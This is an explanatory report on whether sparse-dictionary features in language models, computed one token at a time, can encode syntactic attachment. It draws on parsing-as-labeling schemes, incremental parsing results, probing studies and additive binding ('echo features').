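# Whether sparse dictionary features can express syntactic attachment and other relations between words

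## Syntactic attachment and sparse dictionaries

Syntactic attachment is the relation between a modifier or phrase and the word it depends on in a sentence's structure. In "the flight to Houston", the phrase "to Houston" attaches to "flight". A sparse dictionary is a tool for studying language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which are trained on text to predict the next word. At each word, a model computes a long list of numbers, and a sparse dictionary rewrites that list as a much shorter list of active "features". Many of these features match something a person can name, such as adjectives or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers usually compute features for one word at a time, but attachment always involves two words, so it is not obvious how these features could capture it.

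### Attachment

Consider two sentences that differ only in their last word:

- The carpenter cut the beam with a saw.
- The carpenter cut the beam with a notch.

"The carpenter cuts the beam with a" can end in "saw", which attaches the prepositional phrase to "cuts", or in "notch", which attaches it to "beam". Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-2 model complete 100 prompts of this kind. The carpenter prompt first stated that the carpenter has a saw and the beam has a notch. Across the prompts, the model produced the tool 75% of the time, the attribute 4% and some other word 21%. These results show a strong preference in what the model writes next, but they don't show how a model represents the attachment of a phrase already in the text.

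Linguists often represent attachments with dependency grammar, which describes a sentence entirely through directed links between words. Each link runs from a head word to a dependent. (The usual term is "head", but transformers have parts called "attention heads".) The links form a dependency tree, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing* by three conditions: one word, the root, has no head word; every other word has exactly one; and a unique path leads from the root to each word.

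Grammarians disagree about which word in a prepositional phrase should link it to the rest of the sentence. The guidelines for the *case* relation in Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, choose the noun, so in "cut with a saw", "saw" depends on "cut" and "with" depends on "saw". This keeps languages comparable, because Russian can express "with a quill" using a case ending on the noun and no preposition. A related scheme, Surface Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), makes the preposition the head of the phrase, on the grounds that it determines where the phrase can occur. Annotators can convert one scheme into the other with almost no loss, so the choice makes little substantive difference. From here on, this report treats a prepositional phrase as attaching as a whole, with its link at the preposition.

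In both carpenter sentences, "cut" is the root, with "carpenter" as its subject and "beam" as its object. Each "the" depends on the noun after it, "a" depends on the final noun, and the final noun depends on "with". The trees differ in structure only in the head of "with", which is "cut" when the last word is "saw" and "beam" when it is "notch".

Linguists call the first of these high attachment and the second low attachment. *High* means that the head word sits nearer the root. The terms also cover a choice between two nouns:

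- She painted the lid of the box with a crack.

Here "painted" is the root, "lid" depends on "painted", "of" on "lid" and "box" on "of". "With" depends on "lid" if the lid has the crack (high attachment) and on "box" if the box has it (low attachment). Grammar would also let the phrase attach to "painted", making the crack the tool used for painting, but nobody reads it that way. Nothing in the sentence decides between the two nouns. Researchers have studied this pattern mostly with relative clauses, as in "the lid of the box that had a crack". There, the low reading is preferred in English, according to *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026). In other languages the high reading is preferred or both are allowed, according to *Multilingual Relative Clause Attachment Ambiguity Resolution in Large Language Models* (2025). For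 "with" after a verb and its object, Arnold and Gröbner cite experiments in which people favour the high reading.

Whether an attachment is high or low depends on the other options in the same sentence, so the head word's distance from the root doesn't determine it. "Beam" and "lid" are each one link from the root of their sentence, but "beam" is the low option in the carpenter sentence and "lid" is the high option in the painter sentence. The head word's category doesn't always distinguish the readings either. "Attaches to a noun" fits only one reading of the carpenter sentence but both readings of the painter sentence.

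The attachment of some phrases cannot be decided. *A generative-informed neuro-symbolic framework for syntactic ambiguity resolution* (2026) describes a study of Arabic that labeled each prepositional phrase as attached to the preceding noun, attached to the preceding verb, or unclear.

Manning (2020), in lecture slides on parsing, describes the task as choosing, for each word, which other word it depends on. A whole parse tree is then a compact list with one entry per word, so an eight-word sentence needs eight entries. This format looks well suited to a word-by-word description, except that each entry has to refer to another word in the sentence or, for the root, to none.

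### What a language model holds at each token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in the examples here, one word can count as one token. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers taken from a table, combined with information about its position. The model then revises this vector over a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation vector. It had 512 entries in the original 2017 transformer and has 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

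Every layer makes two additions to the vector. In a notation simplified from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, with $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the activation vector of token $t$ as it enters the layer:

$$\mathbf{m}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_t)$$

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{m}_t + \mathrm{Feedforward}(\mathbf{m}_t)$$

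As the subscripts show, the attention step for token $t$ takes in the vectors of all tokens up to and including $t$. The feedforward step, a small two-layer network also known as an MLP, takes in only the vector of token $t$ and applies the same weights at every position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) also note, in the transformers chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, that attention is the only component whose input includes other tokens.

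An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Leaving aside a final linear map, the output of one attention head at token $t$ is a weighted sum,

$$\mathbf{a}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\,\mathbf{v}_s ,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_s$ is a linear transformation of the vector at token $s$. The weights $\alpha_{ts}$ are positive, sum to one, and come from a query-key score that compares the two tokens. So a weight is a number about a pair of tokens. Once the head has formed the sum, though, what remains at token $t$ is one more vector, which the model adds to the vector already there. Information from several words therefore piles up in one list of numbers. Jurafsky and Martin describe the vector at each position as holding information about its own token and about its neighbours, in different subspaces.

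The sum stops at $t$ because of a mask, which sets the weight of every later token to zero. Without it, learning to predict the next word would be trivial, since the model could copy the answer. (Models of the BERT family have no such mask and use context from both sides.)

The two carpenter sentences share their first seven words, "The carpenter cut the beam with a". Because of the mask, a left-to-right model computes exactly the same vectors for those seven tokens at every layer, whichever noun follows. The vector at "with" is therefore the same in both sentences, even though "with" attaches to a different word in each. The model can first represent the correct attachment at the final noun, where the vectors would differ anyway because "saw" and "notch" are different words.

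Jurafsky and Martin give a parallel case with a pronoun. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" means the chicken, but replacing "tired" with "wide" makes it mean the road. When a left-to-right model processes "it", the deciding word hasn't appeared yet, so the vector there may reflect both meanings. Human readers have the same problem with garden-path sentences, whose opening words suggest a structure that later words rule out. A left-to-right model may therefore be able to store a link only several tokens after the word where a grammarian would mark it.

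### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Reading an activation vector one number at a time reveals little, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) examined a small model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each its own direction in the space of activations. Many directions can share a space with little interference if only a few are in use at once. If this hypothesis is right, one can try to recover the directions by looking for a large set of them, called a dictionary, such that any particular vector can be rebuilt from only a few.

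A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple network that learns such a dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into one value per feature:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right)$$

The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the pattern to which feature $i$ responds, $b_i$ is a constant that shifts the threshold, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ of the active features, each in proportion to its value:

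$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises feature activity, which pushes most features to zero. $\lambda$ sets their balance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a common alternative called TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the $K$ largest values for each vector.

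The largest of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and about 65% of all the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, which leaves up to 35% outside the dictionary. If a model encoded some grammatical fact in that remainder, no feature would represent it.

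A transcoder has the same two halves and a different target. It takes the input $\mathbf{m}$ of a feedforward layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues train it with

$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \lVert \mathrm{Feedforward}(\mathbf{m}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{m}) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{m}),$$

where $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $\mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{m})$ is the decoder's output. An SAE describes what a vector contains at one point in the model, whereas a transcoder stands in for a step of computation. Its features seem about as easy to interpret. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and in 38 of 50 SAE features. For a sense of scale in a more recent model, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) reports transcoders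 for Llama 3.1 8B with 131,072 features per layer, of which 128 stay active on any token. There are also cross-layer transcoders, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes as predicting contributions to the outputs of all later feedforward layers. These reach across layers, not across tokens.

Each of these formulas takes a single token's vector as input. No term in the objective involves two tokens, so shuffling the activation vectors within and across sentences would not change the total loss. The attention weights, which relate pairs of tokens, are not part of the input, but each token's vector already contains the result of attention.

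### Probes, clamping and the question

A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a property from a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries. Peng and colleagues note that such methods can recover a word's part of speech, and which earlier word a pronoun refers to, from the vectors of language models. A successful probe is evidence that the vectors contain the information in an accessible form, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information or whether any single dictionary feature corresponds to it.

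Clamping is an intervention in which the researcher sets a feature to a chosen value while the model runs, passes the altered reconstruction to the later layers and looks for a change in the output. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) gives an example in which turning up a feature for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge.

Even when a feature's activations match a part of speech, changing them may not affect the model's output. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a simplified fragment of English and found an SAE feature that was active only on adjectives. Clamping this feature at values across its whole range had essentially no visible effect on the share of adjectives in the model's output or on whether the sentences were grammatical.

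Suppose a phrase in a sentence attaches to a head word at position $h$ but could have attached to at least one other word. A dictionary receives the activation vector $\mathbf{x}_t$ of one token $t$, late enough in the sentence that the model has processed the words relevant to the choice. Is there a feature, or a small set of features, whose values at $t$ distinguish $h$ from the other candidates, even when the words change and the structure stays the same? If so, does clamping those features make the model continue the text as if the phrase attached to a different word?

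## What it takes for a feature at one token to express a relation between two

A short argument suggests that no such feature can exist:

1. Attachment holds between two positions in a sentence.
2. A sparse dictionary computes a feature's value from the vector at one position.
3. So no feature's value is an attachment.

Both premises are true, and the conclusion is true in the narrow sense that one number at "crack" is not a pair of words. But it doesn't follow that features at one token can't carry information about which word a phrase attaches to, which is the stronger conclusion people usually want from the argument.

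### Where the argument fails

Every word except the root has exactly one head word, so attachment is a function from dependents to head words and can be recorded by listing each dependent's head. The relation involves two positions, but the record can be kept at one of them as long as it points to the other. Keeping it at the dependent is easier, because a head word can have any number of dependents and would need a list of unknown length.

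The second premise holds for ordinary SAEs and transcoders, and for some variants that look like exceptions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs on the query, key and value vectors that attention heads use to compare tokens, but each SAE still maps a single vector to features and back. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a "Temporal" SAE whose training encourages neighbouring tokens to have similar features, but it still learns to reproduce the state of one token at a time.

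The trouble lies in the step from the premises to the conclusion. The vector at token $t$ is itself a function of every token so far, so the feature's value is too:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) = f_i\big(F(w_1, \dots, w_t)\big)$$

Here $F$ stands for everything the model has computed up to that layer, including attention. Because the model has already compared tokens in $F$, the form of this expression allows $f_i$ to be positive exactly when the phrase ending at $t$ attaches to the second noun back, even though the dictionary itself never compares two tokens.

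Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give a minimal example. Imagine a layer that only adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector:

$$\mathbf{x}'_t = \mathbf{x}_t + A\,\mathbf{x}_{t-1}$$

If $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction for a property such as being an adjective, then after this layer $A\mathbf{v}$ marks tokens that come right after an adjective. A feature with the direction $A\mathbf{v}$ therefore expresses a relation between two tokens at just one of them.

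This reply holds only if attention delivers the earlier words in a form that marks how they relate to the current one, which it might not do. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that if a network represented a scene by adding a duck vector to a capybara vector, a duck perched on a capybara would look the same as a capybara perched on a duck. Similarly, if the vector at "crack" were just the sum of directions for "lid", "box" and "crack", it would be the same whichever object had the crack. Wattenberg and Viégas also discuss relations that can be recovered only from two tokens' vectors together, for instance from the difference between them. If a model stored attachment only in that way, the pessimistic conclusion would be right about that model, but as an empirical finding and not a matter of logic.

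### Four grades of expressing attachment

"Expressing attachment" can mean several things, and claims about features often slide between them. The painter sentence separates them well:

- She painted the lid of the box with a crack.

The sentence is ambiguous on its own. The phrase attaches to "lid" if the sentence follows "The lid has a crack" and to "box" if it follows "The box has a crack". The ten words are the same in both versions, so any difference in their vectors comes from the added context. A researcher could then look at the features active on the final word, "crack", in each version.

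The weakest finding would be a feature that *correlates with one reading*, active on "crack" when the box has the crack and inactive when the lid does. The feature could record attachment, but it could equally respond to "box" and "crack" having appeared together a few words earlier. In that case, it might also be active after "The box has a crack, so she returned it because of the crack", where nothing attaches to "box" in the relevant way.

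A feature that seems to express something abstract may mostly respond to particular tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how concentrated the activity of the top-ranked candidates for "reasoning" features was on a small set of tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of them scored above 0.5, the paper's threshold for high dependence on particular tokens. These results concern reasoning rather than syntax, but it is also easy to mistake a word-specific feature for a syntactic one when testing only a handful of ambiguous sentences that share vocabulary.

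A *role feature* comes closer to expressing a relation. It marks what a token does in the sentence, such as "noun inside a phrase that modifies another noun", across many different words. That feature would separate the readings of the carpenter sentence but not those of the painter sentence, where the phrase modifies a noun either way. A finer role, "inside a phrase that modifies the verb's object", would apply if the phrase modifies "lid" but not if it modifies "box". But the problem returns in "She painted the lid of the box on the shelf with a crack", where "box" and "shelf" both follow a preposition, so a feature for "modifies a noun that follows a preposition" can't distinguish them.

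The next grade requires features that *identify the head word*, so that someone who knew the sentence and the feature values at "crack" could point to the right word. A feature can specify either the word itself ("the phrase attaches to 'box'") or where it is ("the phrase attaches to the nearest earlier noun"). Even a narrow feature that is active only when "crack" attaches to "box" would qualify.

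Such a narrow feature would not help with "She painted the cover of the jar with a chip". The highest grade is therefore a *reusable representation*, in which the same small set of features, with the same meanings, works for any pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together in training. A feature meaning "this phrase attaches to the second noun back" would pick out "lid" in one sentence and "cover" in the other, and clamping it should have the same kind of effect in both. This is the grade that matters for the question at the end of the previous section.

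### Whole trees from one label per word

Research on parsing gives a strong reason to think that a reusable per-token code is at least possible. Many parsers, the programs that recover a sentence's tree, score pairs of words or build the tree step by step. Others work like part-of-speech taggers, giving each word one label from a fixed scheme, and the labels together determine the tree. *Dependency Graph Parsing as Sequence Labeling* (2024) defines such a scheme as an injective function $\mathcal{E}: T_n \to L^n$, where $T_n$ is the set of dependency trees for sentences of $n$ words and $L$ is the set of labels. Because the function is injective, two different trees never receive the same sequence of labels, so the labels preserve the whole tree. Parsing by labeling words goes back to 2010, but *Viable Dependency Parsing as Sequence Labeling* (Strzyz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2019) was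 the first to make it competitive for dependency trees.

They compared several schemes. The simplest labels a word with the position of its head word, counting from the start of the sentence. A second uses the offset, which is the head word's position minus the dependent's. A third counts only words of one part of speech, so a label might mean "the second verb to the left". The table shows the last two for the painter sentence. Where the readings differ, the entry for "lid" comes before the slash and the entry for "box" after it. The last column shows another scheme, explained below.

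| Word | Head word | Offset | Head word by part of speech | Four bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | painted | +1 | 1st verb to the right | 0100 |
| painted | none | root | root | 1111 |
| the | lid | +1 | 1st noun to the right | 0100 |
| lid | painted | −2 | 1st verb to the left | 1111 |
| of | lid | −1 | 1st noun to the left | 1001 / 1101 |
| the | box | +1 | 1st noun to the right | 0100 |
| box | of | −2 | 1st preposition to the left | 1110 / 1111 |
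| with | lid / box | −4 / −1 | 2nd / 1st noun to the left | 1101 |
| a | crack | +1 | 1st noun to the right | 0100 |
| crack | with | −2 | 1st preposition to the left | 1110 |

In both offset schemes, the two readings differ only in the label at "with". If a dictionary had one feature per label, the feature for "2nd noun to the left" would be active there in one reading and the feature for "1st noun to the left" in the other. Either feature, together with the position of "with", is enough to find the head word. Neither is specific to lids or boxes, so both would also work in a sentence about jars. The offset labels therefore meet the standard for a reusable representation and are a counterexample to the impossibility argument.

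Bracket labels instead encode the same tree by marking both ends of each link. For a link that runs rightward from a head word, the head word's label contains an opening bracket and the dependent's label contains a closing bracket. Leftward links use a second pair of symbols. A program then reads the labels from left to right with a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. It adds each opening bracket to the stack. At each closing bracket, it removes the top opening bracket, and the word that bracket came from is the dependent's head.

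In the painter sentence, "with" has one closing bracket under both readings, but the opening brackets differ. If the lid has the crack, "lid" has two opening brackets, one for "of" and one for "with", and "box" has none. If the box has the crack, "lid" and "box" have one each. So when the program reaches "with", the bracket on top of the stack comes from "lid" in the first reading and from "box" in the second.

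The number of different bracket labels has no upper limit, because a word can have any number of dependents. Gómez-Rodríguez, Roca and Vilares (2023), in *4 and 7-bit Labeling for Projective and Non-Projective Dependency Trees*, removed this problem by reducing each label to four yes/no facts:

- whether the word lies to the right of its head word (the root counts as a yes);
- whether it is the outermost dependent on that side;
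- whether it has dependents to its left;
- whether it has dependents to its right.

That makes 16 possible labels, enough for any projective tree (one whose links don't cross). Ezquerro, Vilares and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Hierarchical Bracketing Encodings for Dependency Parsing as Tagging* that 12 are enough. Crossing links need more labels. In the ten treebanks (collections of parsed sentences) that Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues tested, four bits covered 98.62% of the links on average, and a seven-bit version with up to 128 labels covered 99.92%.

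None of the four facts refers to any other particular word, and each is the sort of thing a role feature marks. Together, the facts for all the words in a sentence determine every attachment in it. In the table, the two readings differ in two bits. "Of" is the outermost right dependent of "lid" only if "with" doesn't also attach to "lid", and "box" has a right dependent only if "with" attaches to "box". The label at "with" is 1101 in both readings, so a researcher who looked only at that word would see no difference between them, even though the labels for the whole sentence determine where "with" attaches.

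Whether the four-bit code expresses attachment depends on what "express" means. It does if a fixed procedure only has to be able to rebuild the tree from the per-token values. It doesn't if the values at one token must pick out the head word, a standard that offsets meet. This second standard is more useful for interpreting a model, because a person inspecting features normally looks at one token at a time, and clamping is easier to interpret when the difference is in a single feature. But the first standard can't be dismissed, because a model might well spread its record of the tree over several tokens.

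These codes work for more than one kind of grammar. *Tetra-Tagging* (2019) encodes a tree of nested phrases over $n$ words as $2n-1$ two-way choices, or 19 for a ten-word sentence. *A Unifying Theory of Transition-based and Sequence Labeling Parsing* (Gómez-Rodríguez, Strzyz and Vilares, 2020) shows how to turn left-to-right parsing algorithms into per-word labels. *Hierarchical Bracketing Encodings Work for Dependency Graphs* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) extends brackets to structures in which a word can have more than one head word.

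They also work well in practice. One comparison by Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues included hexatagging, which uses eight labels per word, and a parser that scores pairs of words directly. On the Penn Treebank, a standard English collection, hexatagging got both the head word and the type of link right for 96.13% of words, compared with 95.32% for the pair-scoring parser. At least for a system trained on parsed sentences, giving up explicit pairs did not reduce accuracy here.

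Still, a network can learn some codes for a tree much more easily than others. In the 2019 experiments, all the schemes held the same information, but the network found the right head word for only 45.41% of words when the labels were absolute positions. It reached 91.05% with offsets, 93.45% with brackets and 93.99% with offsets by part of speech.

### Counting the features

Suppose instead that a model gave every possible attachment its own direction, and that the dictionary had to find them all. With 10,000 words that can act as modifiers and 10,000 that can act as head words, the number of features is

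$$10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 100{,}000{,}000.$$

That is about three times the size of the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and more than 700 times the size of the transcoders for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) consider a similar proposal, to use a separate concept for each combination of a word and a syntactic slot, and call the number of concepts required "hopelessly large". They instead propose building each combination from a vector for the word and a vector for its role.

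Besides size, rarity is an obstacle, because a dictionary can only learn a feature from examples and most pairs are rare. A sample containing a billion attachments would average ten per pair, but since common words account for most attachments, a large share of the pairs would hardly appear. Wattenberg and Viégas make the general point that $m$ features can form $m^2$ combinations, and that training may produce features for "inspiring" and "architecture" without enough examples of "inspiring architecture" to produce one for the combination. They call the features missed in this way "dark matter".

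But 100 million is a worst case. A feature at the modifier's token doesn't have to specify the modifier, because other features there already do. One feature for each possible head word ("attaches to 'box'", "attaches to 'lid'") would reduce the total to 10,000, well within the range of existing dictionaries. This code fails only when the same word occurs twice, as in "the box beside the box with a crack".

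Offsets need even fewer labels. Covering every distance up to 20 words in either direction takes 40 labels, as does covering the five nearest nouns, verbs, adjectives and prepositions on each side. Longer links would need a few more labels. The number of plain bracket labels could in principle grow without limit, but one English treebank needed only 110, and the highest count was 259, for Ancient Greek.

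| Code | Features needed |
|---|---|
| One per pair of modifier and head word | 100,000,000 |
| One per head word | 10,000 |
| Offsets up to 20 words | 40 |
| Four bits | 16, or 4 if each bit has its own feature |

So the counting rules out a complete set of pair-specific features, but not other per-token features or a partial set of pair-specific ones. A dictionary could reasonably have a feature for a very common combination and none for "crack" and "box".

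### Whether the labels are available from the left

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far come from systems that read the whole sentence before labelling any word. A chatbot's model reads left to right, so it can't reliably store some of the table's labels at the words they describe. The four-bit label at "box" is one example, because whether "box" has a right dependent depends on later words. The offset label at "with" is another if the noun that determines it comes later.

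Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2023), in *On the Challenges of Fully Incremental Neural Dependency Parsing*, measured how much accuracy parsers lose when every part works strictly from left to right. They trained such parsers on 12 languages, using small language models as some of the encoders. For each language, they compared the best of these parsers with the best parser whose encoder saw the whole sentence. The left-to-right parsers found the right head word for 11.2 percentage points fewer words on average, with gaps ranging from 5.3 points in Telugu to 23.1 in Chinese.

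Most of the loss came from labels that had to point to a word not yet read, such as the offset from "the" to its noun. For English, the best parser with offset-type labels scored 61.5%, and the best with bracket labels 74.7%. Delaying each label until the parser had read one more word raised these scores to 81.9% and 88.1%, and a two-word delay raised them to 85.6% and 88.7%. In the carpenter sentence, "saw" or "notch" comes two words after "with", so settling that attachment requires a delay of at least two words. The same group found a similar pattern for trees of nested phrases in *From Partial to Strictly Incremental Constituent Parsing* (2024), where a one-word delay improved the labels from a multilingual GPT model by 15.6 points on average.

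Delaying an attachment in a parser corresponds to recording it at a later token in a language model. Kitaev, Lu and Klein (2022), in *Learned Incremental Representations for Parsing*, built a system that could learn to do this. They passed each sentence through GPT-2, which reads from left to right, and converted the vector at each word into one of a small set of symbols. A second network, which could read the symbols in both directions, had to rebuild the parse tree from the symbols alone. They trained both networks together on parsed sentences, without specifying what the symbols should mean.

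The system scored an F1 of 94.97 on the Penn Treebank with 256 symbols and 93.72 with 32. F1 combines the share of true phrases the system found with the share of its proposed phrases that were right. A comparable parser that added layers reading in both directions on top of GPT-2, and wasn't restricted to symbols, scored 95.10. So five to eight bits per word, computed from the left context alone, hold nearly all the phrase structure that this kind of parser could recover from GPT-2.

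The system did not mark the attachment until it reached the word that settled it. In "The Council approved the proposal on Monday" and "The Council approved the proposal on taxes", it assigned the same symbols up to and including "on". It then assigned symbol 246 to "Monday" and 255 to "taxes", and the second network attached the phrase to the verb in the first sentence and to "proposal" in the second. In the painter sentence, the corresponding word would be "crack".

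The symbols determine the tree jointly, though, and what one symbol contributes depends on the others, so symbol 246 shouldn't be read as "attaches to the verb". In the 32-symbol version, "him" gets symbol 11 in both "Lucas brought the groceries to him" and "Lucas brought the groceries for him", but the system attaches the prepositional phrase to the verb in the first sentence and to "groceries" in the second. The symbols that differ are those for "to" and "for". Symbol 11 also appears on "the". When Kitaev and colleagues tried to replace the second network with a grammar of local rules, the score fell to about 76. This work is good evidence that left-to-right vectors can carry attachment, but much weaker evidence that a single feature would ever correspond to it.

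### Whether models use such a code, and whether training would find it

The parsers above learned their labels from parsed sentences, but a language model is not trained on parse trees, so it could store attachment in some other form or not at all. *Parsing as Pretraining* (Vilares, Strzyz and colleagues, 2020) tested this by leaving a pretrained model unchanged and training only a single linear layer to predict the labels from its vectors. The labels were offsets by part of speech, on an English treebank. With BERT's vectors, the layer found the right head word for 68.1% of words.

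That number should be compared with a baseline, because a classifier can guess many labels from the word alone. For example, "the" nearly always attaches to the next noun to the right. With random word vectors the same layer reached 37.3%, and with GloVe vectors, which are fixed for each word regardless of context, it reached 44.7%. So BERT's use of context accounts for roughly 23 points. However, BERT uses context from both directions, and a probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

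Muñoz-Ortiz, Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2023), in *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars*, repeated the test on 13 languages, with three kinds of label and with randomly initialised copies of the models as controls. The differences between models were much the same for every kind of label. The most important factor was whether the language had been in the model's training data. Skolt Sami had not been, and it had only 200 parsed sentences. With bracket labels, the linear layer scored 9.2% on multilingual BERT's vectors for Skolt Sami and 11.5% on the random copy's. Because the comparison between models was consistent across labels, it is hard to argue that the models contain one kind of label in particular. Their vectors may hold syntactic information from which a linear layer can compute several kinds about equally well.

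Even if a model did use offset labels, an SAE might not learn features for them. Common labels are more likely to get features, and "attaches to the nearest noun on the left" applies to a great many tokens. But an SAE learns a feature for a direction when the feature reduces reconstruction error by enough to outweigh the sparsity penalty for activating it. The training loss doesn't measure how much the direction affects the model's next-word prediction.

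Features that always occur together create a further difficulty because, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. "Of" almost always attaches to a noun just before it, so training an SAE on reconstruction does little to separate a feature for the word "of" from one for attachment to the nearest noun. Only words like "with", which attach differently in different sentences, provide the contrast needed to separate the two kinds of feature.

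Features in existing dictionaries also tend to respond to particular words and phrases. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that SAEs are organised around the most common short sequences of tokens, and that 76% of features responded to at least one token on its own. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two related problems, in which a dictionary splits one concept across several features or absorbs it into others. For example, Wattenberg and Viégas note that the dictionary in *Towards Monosemanticity* had no single feature for English prepositions, but had one for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. A model could therefore have one reusable direction for "second noun back" while its dictionary had a dozen narrower features, each active for certain words or topics. Someone reading the dictionary could not tell this model from one that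 had learned those attachments one by one.

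## Relations stored by combining word and role vectors

Offset labels record where the head word is. A model could instead copy the head word's vector to the modifier's token. In the painter sentence, though, attention can bring both "lid" and "box" into the vector at "crack", so the model also has to mark which noun has the crack.

### Adding transformed vectors

Let $\mathbf{v}_{\text{lid}}$, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{box}}$ and $\mathbf{v}_{\text{crack}}$ be the directions for the three nouns. Their plain sum, as noted earlier, is the same under both readings. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that avoids this, additive matrix binding. To store an ordered pair, the network multiplies each vector by its own fixed matrix and adds the results:

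$$\mathbf{r} = A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{y}$$

Swapping the two vectors in $A\mathbf{x} + B\mathbf{y}$ gives $A\mathbf{y} + B\mathbf{x}$, which differs from the original by $(A - B)(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y})$. In a plain sum, $A$ and $B$ are equal, so the difference is always zero and the order is lost. With two unrelated matrices, the difference is almost never zero.

For the painter sentence, let $A$ mark the head word and $B$ mark a noun that the phrase could have attached to but didn't. The vector at "crack" is then

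$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{crack}} + A\mathbf{v}_{\text{lid}} + B\mathbf{v}_{\text{box}} \quad \text{if the lid has the crack,}$$

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{crack}} + A\mathbf{v}_{\text{box}} + B\mathbf{v}_{\text{lid}} \quad \text{if the box has it.}$$

A later layer can check whether "box" is the head word by taking the dot product of this vector with $A\mathbf{v}_{\text{box}}$. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if $A$ and $B$ are random rotations, the dot product is close to 1 when the box has the crack and close to 0 when the lid does. The readout gets noisier with more roles because each role adds another copy of every word's direction to the same space.

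Attention layers do something similar, since each attention head applies its own matrix to what it collects from earlier tokens. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match isn't exact. Real layers include nonlinear steps, a single head's matrix discards part of its input, and different heads may not write in nearly perpendicular directions. A model can also encode order without separate matrices, as the small transformer in *Order by Scale* does by giving the vectors different weights.

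### Echo features

If a model used additive binding, what would a sparse dictionary find? The vectors above are already sums of a few directions, which suits an SAE. Wattenberg and Viégas work through the case $\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{x} + A\mathbf{y}$, where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$ are both sparse sums of the same $m$ feature directions. From the dictionary's side, $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse sum of $2m$ directions, so training is likely to produce $2m$ features:

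$$\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_m, \; A\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, A\mathbf{v}_m$$

They call the duplicates "echo features", because $\mathbf{v}_i$ and $A\mathbf{v}_i$ stand for the same concept in different positions. In the painter example, "box" would have three features: one for the word itself, one for "box" as the head word and one for "box" as the rejected candidate.

Echoes are useful for expressing attachment, although Wattenberg and Viégas present them as a nuisance because they enlarge the dictionary with features that look unrelated. The feature with direction $A\mathbf{v}_{\text{box}}$ means "attaches to 'box'", so it identifies the head word. It also works for modifiers that never attached to "box" in the training data, because its direction doesn't depend on the modifier. Having one such feature per head word gives the code that needed 10,000 features in the earlier count.

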